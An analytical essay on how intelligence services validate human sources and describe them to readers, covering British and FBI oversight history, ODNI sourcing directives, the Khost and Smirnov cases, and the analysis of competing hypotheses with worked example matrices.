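*A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) quotes a former senior officer of Britain's SIS, who told Davies that the bond between handler and agent "tends to make sheep out of goats". That is one person's testimony, and there is very little systematic research on the subject. Most of the evidence comes from veterans' recollections, a few FBI figures and inquiries into cases that went wrong. This evidence cannot show how often handlers overrate their sources. The closest experiments are on business decisions. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing division of an imaginary company if they had originally chosen to back it. Handlers might behave the same way, but unlike the students they have private knowledge that may justify persisting.

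### The steps of validation

Services try to correct for handler bias through asset validation, the continuing check of a source. The US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Management* (2019) describes its aim as helping to ensure that a source's information is accurate, authentic, reliable and "free from undisclosed influence". For example, if a woman told an embassy officer that she keeps the accounts at a missile factory, and that it is buying far more guidance parts than her government admits, validation would include checking whether her information is accurate and whether anyone is secretly influencing what she reports.

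The service first has to establish her bona fides, meaning that she is who she says she is and works at the factory. The FBI rules in Laycock's *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*, which the Attorney General approved in December 2020, also require agents to record a new source's criminal history and any earlier work for another agency. The earlier work matters because a fabricator whom one service has rejected may well try another.

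Her access is a separate question, because a genuine employee may know very little. An accountant would see invoices but might not know what the parts were for. The handler should therefore ask how she learned each fact.

Once a source has delivered several reports, the service can start to build a record of her accuracy. The FBI does this through a production review, in which somebody gathers everything a source has reported and tries to verify it.

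The FBI's rules require agents to record a source's motive and anything the source wants in return. The motive suggests which errors to look for, though a bad motive doesn't make a report false. If the accountant wants her manager arrested, the service should be most careful with reports that incriminate him or her. The rules also forbid payments that depend on a conviction, because these would reward a source for accusing people.

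Signs that a hostile service controls a source might include unexplained travel, a lucky escape from a police check, or a long run of true reports that did the other side no harm. The service running the source can also test her by asking about facts it already knows.

All these judgements go out of date. A source might move to another department and hide it to keep her payments, or the security police might catch her and force her to cooperate. The FBI requires a review of every source's file at least once a year. If a review goes badly, the service can close the source. At the FBI, the agent records the reasons and normally tells the source. If the FBI closed the source for cause, the agent needs a supervisor's approval for any further contact. The service also has to warn everyone who relied on the earlier reports, which the DIA failed to do properly with Source Two.

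The WMD Commission pointed out in Curveball's case that analysts can do only part of this work. An analyst at headquarters can't tell from the reports whether the accountant was at work that month, or whether she owes money to a man in the security police. Only people who are in contact with her or can look into her circumstances can find that out. That is usually the handler, so the service also needs somebody who does not run the source but can read the whole file and challenge the handler's account.

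### Britain's Requirements sections

SIS had people in that role for most of its history. After the First World War, the military and the Foreign Office posted their own intelligence staff inside the service to press for the information they wanted. These groups became the Requirements sections, which passed requests to the operators, known as the Production side, then checked the reports that came back and sent them to the ministries. After the Second World War, the director of Requirements sat on SIS's board alongside the director of Production.

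The officers in these sections always promoted SIS's reports to its readers as well as checking quality. Davies observes that a manufacturer would see a conflict of interest in combining marketing with quality control, but thinks the combination was efficient in an intelligence service.

The checkers' position weakened from the mid-1970s. SIS's chief, Maurice Oldfield, moved the armed forces' representatives out of Requirements, so its director lost their backing on the board. In 1979, after years of cuts, SIS merged Requirements and Production under a single director, with a deputy in charge of the checkers. It also began to seat the checkers for each region beside the operators. The officer who spoke of sheep and goats recalled that older colleagues worried about independence, but said the checkers got to know the agents better and became more alert to fabrication.

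In further cuts after the Cold War, SIS lost a quarter of its staff and 40 per cent of its senior posts. It abolished the deputy's post and put the Requirements sections under the area controllers, the managers responsible for producing intelligence from each region. A checker who doubted a source now worked for a manager who needed that source's reports. According to an SIS official who gave evidence to Lord Butler's review, the service also filled the checking posts with increasingly junior officers.

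Sir Richard Dearlove, SIS's chief before the Iraq war, told Butler it was hard to spare experienced officers for checking when only they could produce intelligence. Davies answers that checking needs few people and makes a disproportionate difference to quality. He counts at least three occasions between 1974 and 1994 when SIS sacrificed checking to protect operations.

Butler traced the weakness to the post-Cold War cuts of the 1990s. Davies thinks it began 20 years earlier, but he partly supports Butler by saying the system worked reasonably well until those cuts. Weak checking can't be the whole explanation for Iraq, because the same service produced the British intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which Butler judged much more successful. However, Butler did not publish a comparable breakdown of the sources in those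 cases, so they may have needed less checking.

In January 2005 the prime minister's spokesman said SIS had restored the post of deputy director for Requirements. Davies thought this only put the service back where it had been in 1993, and argued that the checkers needed their own seat on the board again.

### Bulger, Leung and the rules of 2006

American rules on informants changed largely because of James "Whitey" Bulger, a gangster who committed murder and racketeering in Boston while he was an FBI informant. When prosecutors were about to charge him, his former handler, John Connolly, tipped him off and he fled. The FBI did not catch him until 2011.

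Another handler had an 18-year sexual relationship with Katrina Leung, one of the FBI's highest-paid counterintelligence sources, who allegedly also worked for China. She had access to sensitive FBI information during that time. In 2006 the inspector general blamed inattentive oversight and poor supervision.

That December the Attorney General issued *The Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources* (Department of Justice, 2006), which treated more than five consecutive years of service as a risk in itself. The FBI had to give each long-term source an enhanced review every five years. A committee of FBI officials and prosecutors also had to approve the source's continued use, unless the source worked only on national security or foreign intelligence. A separate FBI policy required the head of a field office to approve any agent who handled the same source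 for more than five years.

In January 2008 the CIA's director, as national manager for human intelligence, issued a directive setting common standards for validating sources at American agencies that collect intelligence from people.

### What the inspector general found in 2019

By May 2019 nearly half of the FBI's long-term sources were waiting for their enhanced review. The number of people working on validation at headquarters had fallen from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019. The FBI had marked some of these analysts' posts for removal because it expected budget cuts. When the cuts turned out smaller, it moved the posts to field offices instead of restoring them. For about a year, a single supervisor did all the long-term reviews and thought the backlog was impossible to clear.

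The FBI had also changed its priorities. From 2013 it ranked sources by a risk score that gave only moderate weight to long service, and in December 2015 it removed long service from the score. It did not ask the Justice Department to change the rule that still required the five-year reviews.

The reviews were also limited. The reviewer examined only one year of the file in depth, even if the source had served for ten, and the summary of the source's output did not include corroboration. DOJ OIG found that staff were instructed to report only facts, not conclusions or recommendations. One analyst could suggest by telephone that a handler give a source a polygraph test but could not put the suggestion in the validation report.

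Several officials blamed the courts for this reluctance. Prosecutors may have to give the defence any document that damages a witness's credibility, and some prosecutors' offices would not use a source with negative remarks on file. But leaving out the remarks deprives prosecutors of information they may be legally required to disclose.

The figures on handlers were incomplete because the FBI's database could not produce a full list. In a partial sample from 2018, 37 sources had kept the same handler for at least five years. Eight of their files gave no reason for this. The other 29 generally cited the source's trust in the agent, their rapport and the source's productivity. A good partnership would produce all three, but so would a relationship in which the agent had lost objectivity. The FBI gave the inspector general no evidence that it had ever refused a request to keep the same handler.

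In 2018 the FBI extended a new kind of review to all its field offices. Each office chose its own important sources for review. Headquarters wrote a factual report on each one, a panel at the field office decided whether to keep the source, and headquarters then agreed or objected. By September 2018 the panels had considered 718 sources and closed 39. Headquarters agreed with all 679 decisions to keep a source.

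Headquarters' 679 agreements in a row are hard to reconcile with independent checking. If headquarters had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to each decision, the chance of such a run would be about one in 900. A former head of the headquarters unit told the inspector general that the unit's role was to support the field offices, not to oversee them. Some officials also suspected that field offices were choosing "softballs" for review and holding back their troublesome sources, but the inspector general did not test that suspicion.

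The committee that included prosecutors was much less compliant. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it made 414 decisions on long-term sources, and in about a third of them it closed the source or attached a condition or question. One closed source was a child sex offender. The contrast suggests that outsiders help, but the two groups of sources differed, and some of the committee's conditions were minor, such as asking for a missing approval. The rules called for ten voting members, but two members, one from the FBI and one from the Justice Department, made most of the decisions.

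### The FBI's reply and the new rules

The FBI accepted all the inspector general's recommendations but did not think long service was a useful sign of risk, and wanted to look for better signs. The inspector general thought that, after the past scandals, the FBI needed strong evidence before it stopped treating long service as a risk factor. Comparing misconduct among long-serving and newer sources would have helped to settle the question, but the audit did not do this. The Bulger and Leung cases can't settle it, because any source who serves for 20 years has more time to cause a scandal than a newer one.

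The FBI got most of what it wanted in December 2020. Under the agreement attached to Laycock's proposals, the committee would stop reviewing every long-term source once the FBI had a working risk model. The FBI would instead sort its sources into four risk tiers. Each quarter, it would randomly pick at least 60 sources that it had not validated in the past year, with equal numbers from each tier.

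Field offices can't keep troublesome sources out of a random draw. The results also let the FBI estimate how common problems are in each tier, which it could not do with sources the offices chose themselves. The committee would review 240 of these sources a year, more than the roughly 146 decisions a year it made before.

The draw can miss a particular source for years. With 15 picks a quarter from a tier of 300, a source would have roughly a 36 per cent chance of not being picked in five years. In a tier of 3,000, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The new system therefore depends heavily on putting the right people in the high-risk tier. It still leaves out sources used for national security investigations and foreign intelligence, the fields where a foreign service is most likely to control a source.

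### The bomber at Khost

On 30 December 2009, a Jordanian doctor named Humam al-Balawi arrived at a CIA base near Khost, Afghanistan. Jordanian intelligence had recruited him, and the CIA hoped he would lead it to Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Nobody searched him before he reached the group waiting to meet him. He set off a bomb that killed nine other people, seven of them CIA officers and contractors.

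Balawi had offered impressive proof of access, reportedly including a video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda figure. But an agent controlled by al-Qaeda could get such a video far more easily than an honest one. Suppose the CIA thought he was 80 per cent likely to be honest, and that 5 per cent of honest agents but 50 per cent of controlled ones could supply such a video. The video should have lowered the chance that he was honest to 29 per cent. Validators have to assess access and loyalty separately because evidence for one can count against the other.

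About three weeks before the attack, a Jordanian officer warned a CIA officer in Amman that Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda. The CIA officer did not pass on the warning, reportedly suspecting that the Jordanian was jealous of the colleague who handled Balawi. The Jordanian may have been jealous and still have been right about Balawi. In 2010 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, said an internal review had found that the agency had not fully vetted Balawi or taken enough precautions.

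No CIA officer had met Balawi before that day. As with Curveball, the agency depended on a foreign service and needed to see the man for itself. This justified meeting him, but not letting him in without a search.

### Alexander Smirnov's report

*United States of America v. Alexander Smirnov* (2024) is the Department of Justice's indictment of an FBI source. In June 2020, when Joe Biden was running for president, Smirnov told his handler that executives at Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had admitted to paying bribes to Biden and his son Hunter. The handler recorded this on the form the FBI uses for sources' unverified claims.

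The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that, according to the indictment, Smirnov had only routine business contacts with Burisma, starting in 2017, and had expressed bias against Biden before he made the allegations. Biden left office as vice-president in January 2017, so the date of Smirnov's first contact was an important test of his access. The FBI eventually checked his travel records and other information and concluded that he was lying, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s DOJ Is Helping a Convicted FBI Informant Tied to Russian Intelligence* (2026). When agents interviewed him again in September 2023, he repeated some of the claims, changed others and added a new story that prosecutors also called false.

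The handler was right to record the allegation, because the form is for unchecked claims, but the bias and the dates were both good reasons to check it early. Members of Congress obtained the form and published it in July 2023, before the case against Smirnov became public. Republicans had demanded its release while acknowledging that they could not confirm the allegations (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025 a judge sentenced Smirnov to six years in prison for the false report and for tax offences. The title of the Mother Jones article indicates that the Justice Department has since supported him, but that does not change what his travel records showed.

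### Independence or closeness

A checker from a separate unit has less reason to protect a source but usually knows the source only through the file the handler wrote. The handler may leave out an awkward detail because it no longer seems important. A checker who works alongside the handler is more likely to hear about it, but may also come to share the handler's confidence in the source.

The British experience suggests that checkers and operators can sit together without much harm. Davies thinks checking still worked reasonably well after 1979, when the checkers sat beside the operators but had their own deputy director. It failed after SIS put the checkers under the managers who needed the reports. The FBI's headquarters unit was separate from the field offices but agreed with them every time, so a separate office does not guarantee independence. The most important conditions seem to be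 that checkers can object without harming their careers and have the authority to make their objections count.

Another option is to have a second person get to know the source. After the Leung case, the inspector general recommended that a second agent regularly join the handler's meetings with the source. In August 2019 the inspector general had still not finished assessing the FBI's response. A second agent could also grow attached to the source, but could at least compare the handler's reports with what the source actually said.

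Changing handlers every few years lets a new officer assess the source, but the service may lose the source as a result. Some people will talk only to an officer they trust, and some subjects are so technical that few officers can ask useful questions. FBI policy allows exceptions for technical expertise and for a shortage of suitable agents. A new handler also knows much less about the source at first, and one FBI coordinator told the inspector general that new handlers can know about a source's risks only if somebody has written them down.

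## Rules for showing readers the sources, 2004 to 2026

Checks on a source are little use to a minister who never hears the results. In the Iraq cases, readers saw phrases such as "credible" and "direct access" but could not tell that the service behind a report had never questioned the person who claimed to have the information. Lord Butler, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, found that readers were not fully aware of "the access and background of key informants".

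Britain and the United States both responded with rules on describing sources. The rules are meant to let decision-makers see how narrow or weak the evidence is without reading the secret file. They may still act on one exile's word, but they should know they are doing so.

### Britain's standard descriptions

In March 2005 the UK government reported that its agencies had worked on standard terms for describing sources, including intercepted messages as well as human informants. The government's main intelligence assessments also gained a box headed "Assessment Base", which shows how much secret intelligence and other information each assessment is based on. Officials circulated a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence, and the agencies agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more experts when necessary.

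A leaked newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, shows what the new descriptions looked like (The Intercept, *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports*, 2018). According to the newsletter, the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, would soon add a line to its reports on the source's access, identity and reliability, starting with reports on Iran. Access could be direct or indirect. Identity meant the source's name or role, where known. Reliability could be "reliable", "uncertain" or "unknown". In the newsletter's example, an intercepted exchange between "Admiral A" and "Captain B" was labelled as having direct access and uncertain reliability.

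The draft definitions were looser than the labels suggest. "Direct" covered people who knew a fact themselves, but also people who appeared to be in contact with somebody who did. That may be reasonable for intercepted conversations, but for human sources it would hide the difference between a witness and someone in contact with a witness, which was the problem with the British source "on trial". "Unknown" meant a new source with "no reason to question accuracy", which is more favourable to a new source than the F in the letter-and-number grade.

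The British standards now come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that grew out of the Butler reforms. PHIA (2025) tells analysts to say which sources matter most to their key judgements and, where appropriate, to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence as a whole. It also tells them to keep a fully referenced version for auditors.

Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the rating reflects the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. "Moderate" could therefore mean thin sources or just a fast-moving situation, so readers need the written explanation that accompanies the rating.

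### The American directives

A 2004 law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the American intelligence agencies, and called for standards that included properly describing the quality and reliability of sources. ODNI issued two directives in 2007 and replaced both in 2015. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, lists nine standards of good analytic practice. The first is to describe the quality and credibility of the sources. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains how to do this.

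| Element | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the report's originator, date, classification and an identifier for finding it | Required when the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on it |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects one source's quality or credibility | Required, preferably in the main text and otherwise in the endnote |
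| Source summary statement | An account of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources taken together | "Strongly encouraged" |
| Appended reference citation | Background material that supports no particular judgement | Optional |

A descriptor may cover the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise. It may also cover possible deception, the age of the information, its accuracy and completeness, and technical details of how an agency collected it. These are suggestions, so an analyst could describe a source's excellent access and leave out that nobody had validated the source.

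Analysts must take the descriptor for a secret source from the original report, and must explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for them to describe a doubtful source as "credible". But if the officer who wrote the original report described the source misleadingly, the analyst will probably repeat the mistake. Many of the warnings about Curveball were in e-mails and private conversations, so an analyst copying a descriptor from a report would not have seen them.

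Endnotes are also limited because they identify reports, not people. Curveball alone could have accounted for almost 100 citations. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* similarly argues that a reader given forty footnotes in a due diligence report may understand the evidence no better than a reader given none.

The summary statement is meant to prevent this. The analyst should use it to say which sources matter most to the key judgements and which of them meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. It would probably have helped readers of Curveball's reporting more than any other element, but ODNI does not require it.

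### A sentence rewritten

Suppose that an American assessment contains this sentence:

> Multiple sensitive sources report that Country A has resumed making nerve agent at a plant near its capital.

The analyst has four reports. Three came through a foreign service from a chemist who is seeking asylum and says he worked at the plant until last year. The fourth came from an exile who heard the story from friends. "Multiple sensitive sources" is literally true, but most readers would imagine something much stronger. Following the directives, the analyst might write:

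> There is a roughly even chance that Country A has resumed making nerve agent at a plant near its capital. A chemist who says he worked there until last year reports seeing production. A foreign intelligence service handles him, and no US officer has met him or confirmed that he worked there. He is seeking asylum, which gives him a reason to exaggerate.

Endnotes would identify the reports and the country whose service supplied them. The analyst would then add a summary statement:

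> This judgement depends on one person, whom we have never met. He is the source of three of our four reports. The fourth is hearsay that may have started with him, so we do not treat it as corroboration. Satellite images show activity at the plant but not what it makes. We have low confidence in the judgement.

Directive 203 defines "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 per cent. It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the basis for the judgement. Writing the summary of the sources may change the analyst's judgement, since it is hard to call something "very likely" just before admitting that it depends on a source the analyst does not know.

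### Exemptions and public versions

Directive 206 applies only to the types of product that each agency designates in consultation with ODNI. An agency can request an exemption for a whole type of product if critical circumstances will consistently prevent it from complying. In a crisis, it can issue an assessment without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days, which may be too late for a decision about an air strike.

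Agencies remove the sourcing information before they publish an assessment, and may reduce or remove it in copies for readers with lower security clearances. A separate directive of 2017, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, says that these sanitised versions must keep facts, judgements, confidence levels and probabilities consistent with the original. An American agency that followed this rule could not drop warnings about uncertainty, as the British dossier did in 2002. But the public would still have to take the stated confidence on trust. In the nerve-agent example, a newspaper reader would learn that the agency had low confidence, but not that the reason was its reliance on one chemist it had never met.

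### Open sources and AI tools

On 2 December 2024 ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The new version is unclassified, so companies and allied governments can use it too.

Pangea Research explains that the standard separates publicly available information, such as a news article, from commercially available information, such as a satellite image that a company sells. Readers can usually check the article, but may have to pay to see the image. Full assessments must describe the quality of their sources, while a daily media summary only has to identify them. The agency must keep a record, for at least a year, of any web page or post that helped shape the conclusions and is likely to change.

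When a company repackages somebody else's data, the citation should include who created the data, where it is held and what the company changed. Otherwise a reader could mistake two databases that copied the same record for independent sources.

The standard also requires analysts to cite AI tools. For software that recognises objects in images, a reader would need to know its accuracy and the confidence threshold for reporting a match. For a generative model, the version and the prompt matter, because changing either can change the answer. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's example descriptor for generative AI, which names an invented platform and gives a prompt asking for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The descriptor lets a reader repeat the request but does not indicate whether anybody checked that the citations were real.

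Pangea Research compares an AI tool with a human source, treating the tool's training data as the equivalent of a source's access to information and its accuracy rate as the equivalent of a source's reliability. The comparison works fairly well for image recognition. A language model that summarises reports is more like an interpreter or an intermediary, and the reader still needs to know who wrote the reports and how they got their information. If the model summarises ten reports from one informant, the summary should not be counted as an additional source.

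### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* and ODNI's *Policies* page still listed the 2015 versions of both directives. ODNI's page also listed the 2024 standard and carried a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The known changes concerned other subjects. ODNI withdrew its directives on diversity and gender identity in January 2025 and later amended those on harassment and disability. It also made a technical amendment to its AI directive to reflect President Trump's orders on diversity and gender, according to ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

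Analysts may nevertheless find the rules harder to follow. Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. An analyst would then take a risk by writing that a judgement the White House welcomes depends on one unvetted person. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their work to suit a policy, and lets them complain in confidence to an ODNI official, the analytic ombuds. But Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) describes ODNI as losing momentum and having tense relations with the CIA and the White House. That makes the ombuds a less reassuring safeguard, though none of this evidence shows that descriptions of sources have become worse.

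### Can evaluators agree on what good sourcing looks like?

ODNI and the agencies regularly grade assessments against Directive 203. The grades mean little if two evaluators grade the same assessment differently. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether evaluators agree in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, using a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale.

In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London spent about half an hour with the scale, then rated 27 written answers to reasoning problems. Three students rated each answer on eight criteria, mostly from poor to excellent. The students' agreement was 0.29 on a statistic where 0 means no consistency and 1 means perfect consistency. It fell to zero when the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication.

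In the second experiment, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report. They then worked alone on 13 answers from the first experiment. Agreement rose to 0.61 for the ten answers that had three raters. The correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

The training probably helped, but perhaps less than the results suggest. The researchers chose the 13 answers that had produced the least agreement the first time, and some of those would probably have produced more agreement the second time even without training. Students who had practised together also rated the same answer, so they may have agreed because of a habit their group had just formed. With so few answers, the plausible range for the 0.61 result ran from below zero to 0.89.

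Even after training, the students disagreed substantially about how well an answer described its sources, though they improved on other criteria, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Marcoci and colleagues also found that individual raters remained unreliable, and concluded that no one should evaluate a report alone. ODNI's practice is better than using a single rater, since two evaluators rate each product independently and discuss it before a third checks the result. ODNI's evaluators are also professionals with far more training than the students had.

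Under its directive, ODNI must report the results of its reviews to Congress. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the writing of Directive 203, said in 2008 that data on thousands of products showed "we're getting better". Marcoci and colleagues point out that it is unclear what "better" meant. A product can score well for describing its sources and still reach the wrong conclusion. Marcoci and colleagues mention the historian Richard Immerman's claim that a few studies had linked good practice to accuracy, but they had no access to those studies. Their own experiments did not test accuracy, or whether a good description of the sources changes decision-makers' choices.

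Critics such as the intelligence scholar John Gentry say that most of these standards were common practice before 2004 and are too broad to be informative. The students' low agreement suggests that the standards are not just common sense, though it fits the complaint that they are vague. Other critics blame the Iraq failure mainly on policymakers, whom better endnotes would not have stopped. This is a good reason to expect only modest benefits from the rules, but ministers are at least easier to hold responsible if they received a clear warning and ignored it than if they were never warned.

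### Exposure and boilerplate

Intelligence officers' most serious objection is that a good descriptor can identify the source. If only four chemists left a plant last year, "a chemist who left last year" could get one of them killed. Agencies can reduce this risk by restricting the most detailed version, giving other readers a vaguer one, and leaving out parts of an endnote. Each step protects the source but withholds information from some readers, as when SIS kept its "on trial" report from the chemical weapons specialists who might have challenged it.

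Many of the most useful facts about a source concern the service's own checks, which makes the conflict less severe. An analyst can write that a judgement depends on one person, that no officer has met that person and that nobody has confirmed their job, without revealing much about who they are. Readers of Curveball's reports would have learned most of what they needed to know from those three facts. A source's access to information is harder to disguise, and the agency may have to choose between "a chemist at the plant" and "a person with technical knowledge".

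Descriptors can also become boilerplate if a hurried analyst pastes the same phrase under every report, and readers may stop noticing it. Standard terms, such as GCHQ's, make this more likely, but they also let readers compare reports quickly and discourage private meanings like the one "credible" had in Curveball's case. Free text can record an odd detail, such as a source's story improving after he met a journalist, but only if the analyst writes it down. A summary statement is harder to reuse because the mix of sources changes with each assessment, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

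## Competing hypotheses and deception checklists, from the 1970s to current tests

An analyst can use a source summary to warn a minister that a judgement depends on one person whom nobody has met, but the analyst still has to decide how likely that person's story is. Without access to the source, the analyst can't question or test him, but can ask what else might have produced the same report. The analyst can then work out what they would expect to find under each explanation in satellite images, purchase records or the source's account of how he knows. The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for doing this.

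### From the Nosenko dispute to the training courses

Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who feared for his career over the Nosenko affair, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) partly because of that affair. He had read Tennent Bagley's case against Nosenko, known as the "Thousand Pager", and found it persuasive. Then he read the defence by Bruce Solie of the Office of Security and changed his mind. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, writes in CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer wondered how two opposite arguments could both look well supported. Heuer decided that each, like a lawyer's brief, had been built from evidence selected to support it.

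Heuer moved from operations to analysis in 1975. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) republished articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In the 1980s he also helped teach a new CIA course on deception. Bruce reports that a recent student used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing an accidental fire had crippled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The case is encouraging, but Bruce helped run the course and does not say how often the method failed.

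ACH spread widely after the intelligence failures over the 11 September 2001 attacks and Iraq. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the 2004 intelligence reform law made structured techniques of this kind mandatory. By March 2008 they were the basis of the Defense Intelligence Agency's foundation courses for analysts, according to DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). According to the 2018 paper, a US government handbook of 2009 called ACH "highly effective" but cited no evidence. ACH's appeal is easy to understand, because analysts who use it start by listing alternative hypotheses, which Curveball's analysts seem to have overlooked.

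### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each explanation.
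4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that fits all of them.
5. Work down each column and try to reject explanations.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Heuer thought analysts usually pick a favourite explanation and look for evidence that supports it, which they nearly always find because the same evidence fits other explanations too. He compared such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. So in step 5 analysts usually favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. In later versions, analysts score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up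 only the negative scores.

### An electrician and a hidden hall

Suppose a foreign service passes on a report from an electrician who says he wired a hall beneath a furniture warehouse and that it contained centrifuges for enriching uranium. The service won't let anyone else meet him. His report might be true, an honest error, a fabrication, or a story that a hostile service planted. In this matrix, a 0 means the evidence is neutral or fits the explanation.

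| Evidence | True | Honest error | Fabricated | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His account is detailed and technically sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He is seeking asylum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Satellite images show an unusually large power supply | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A payroll confirms that he worked there | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| He saw the machines only under covers | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| There is no sign that the country bought the power converters centrifuges need | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
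| Total | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

The first two items fit every explanation, so the analyst would remove them in step 4. The technical detail might impress a reader more than anything else in the report, but it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The power supply and the payroll are evidence only against fabrication, because a hostile service would probably choose a real worker and a real building.

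The covers are the most useful piece of evidence. An electrician who saw only shapes could easily mistake another machine for a centrifuge. If the hall held centrifuges, he would probably have seen one uncovered at some point, and someone inventing the story would be more likely to claim a clear view. The missing purchases count only against the report being true.

Honest error scores best. The electrician may have wired a real hall that contains something else. In step 6, the analyst would ask whether the country could have bought the converters secretly. If it could, the missing purchases would be only weak evidence against the report, and the score for a true report would improve to −1.

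### The same matrix with probabilities

As an optional refinement, Heuer suggested applying Bayes' rule to the matrix. The analyst puts in each cell the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were correct. The figures here are invented but match the scores above.

| | True | Honest error | Fabricated | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| Detailed account | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
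| Seeking asylum | 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Large power supply | 80% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| On the payroll | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Machines under covers | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| No purchases found | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Final probability (rounded) | 13% | 77% | 8% | 3% |

To get the last row, the analyst multiplies the figures in each column and divides the result by the total for all four columns. Honest error is still the most likely explanation, but the order of the other three changes. Using ACH, the analyst ranked fabrication last and could not separate "true" from "planted". Here fabrication is more than twice as likely as planting, because fabricators are much more common to begin with. The asylum request also makes fabrication a little more likely. The analyst discarded it under ACH because it fits all four explanations, but it fits fabrication best.

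The Bayesian version depends on guesses, and its exact percentages can make them look more reliable than they are. But another analyst can directly challenge the 5 per cent estimate for planting, whereas ACH has no place to record such an estimate.

### Faults in the scoring

Both versions depend on which explanations the analyst lists, and nothing in the matrix shows when the best one is missing. If the analyst had forgotten honest error, the calculated probability that the report was true would have been 55 per cent instead of 13, and ACH would have ranked "true" and "planted" joint first.

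Analysts can also go wrong by counting evidence from the same origin twice. Suppose the analyst consults a second trade database, which also shows no purchases because it copied the first. Treating it as new evidence would lower the score for a true report from −2 to −3, and the Bayesian probability from 13 per cent to under 4. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which ACH users tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

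ACH also ignores supporting evidence when it ranks hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses. Four items of evidence strongly support the first and one strongly contradicts it. One item weakly supports the second, one weakly contradicts it and three are neutral. ACH ranks the second higher because it counts only the evidence against each, which gives the second a score of −1 and the first −2. Heuer borrowed the idea of rejecting hypotheses from science, where a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but few claims about a particular building are so easy to disprove.

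The scores also depend on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Three analysts could agree that five items count weakly against one explanation and three count more strongly against another, and still produce three different rankings. Heuer warned that counting minuses gives only a rough order and that analysts must decide for themselves. This is sensible advice, but it means the method doesn't help them with the hardest part of the judgement.

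### Four deception checklists

A matrix doesn't show how plausible it is that a hostile service planted the story. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of structured techniques together, recommended four checklists for judging this, called MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* cites their handbook for MOM and POP.

MOM stands for motive, opportunity and means. The state's motive might be to make foreigners look foolish by searching an empty warehouse, or to draw them away from another site. It would also need a way to reach the electrician (opportunity) and the skill to prepare him (means). *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* adds costs and benefits. One cost here is that a story about secret centrifuges would bring the state more scrutiny. A motive is weak evidence by itself, since almost any state under suspicion has some reason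 to mislead.

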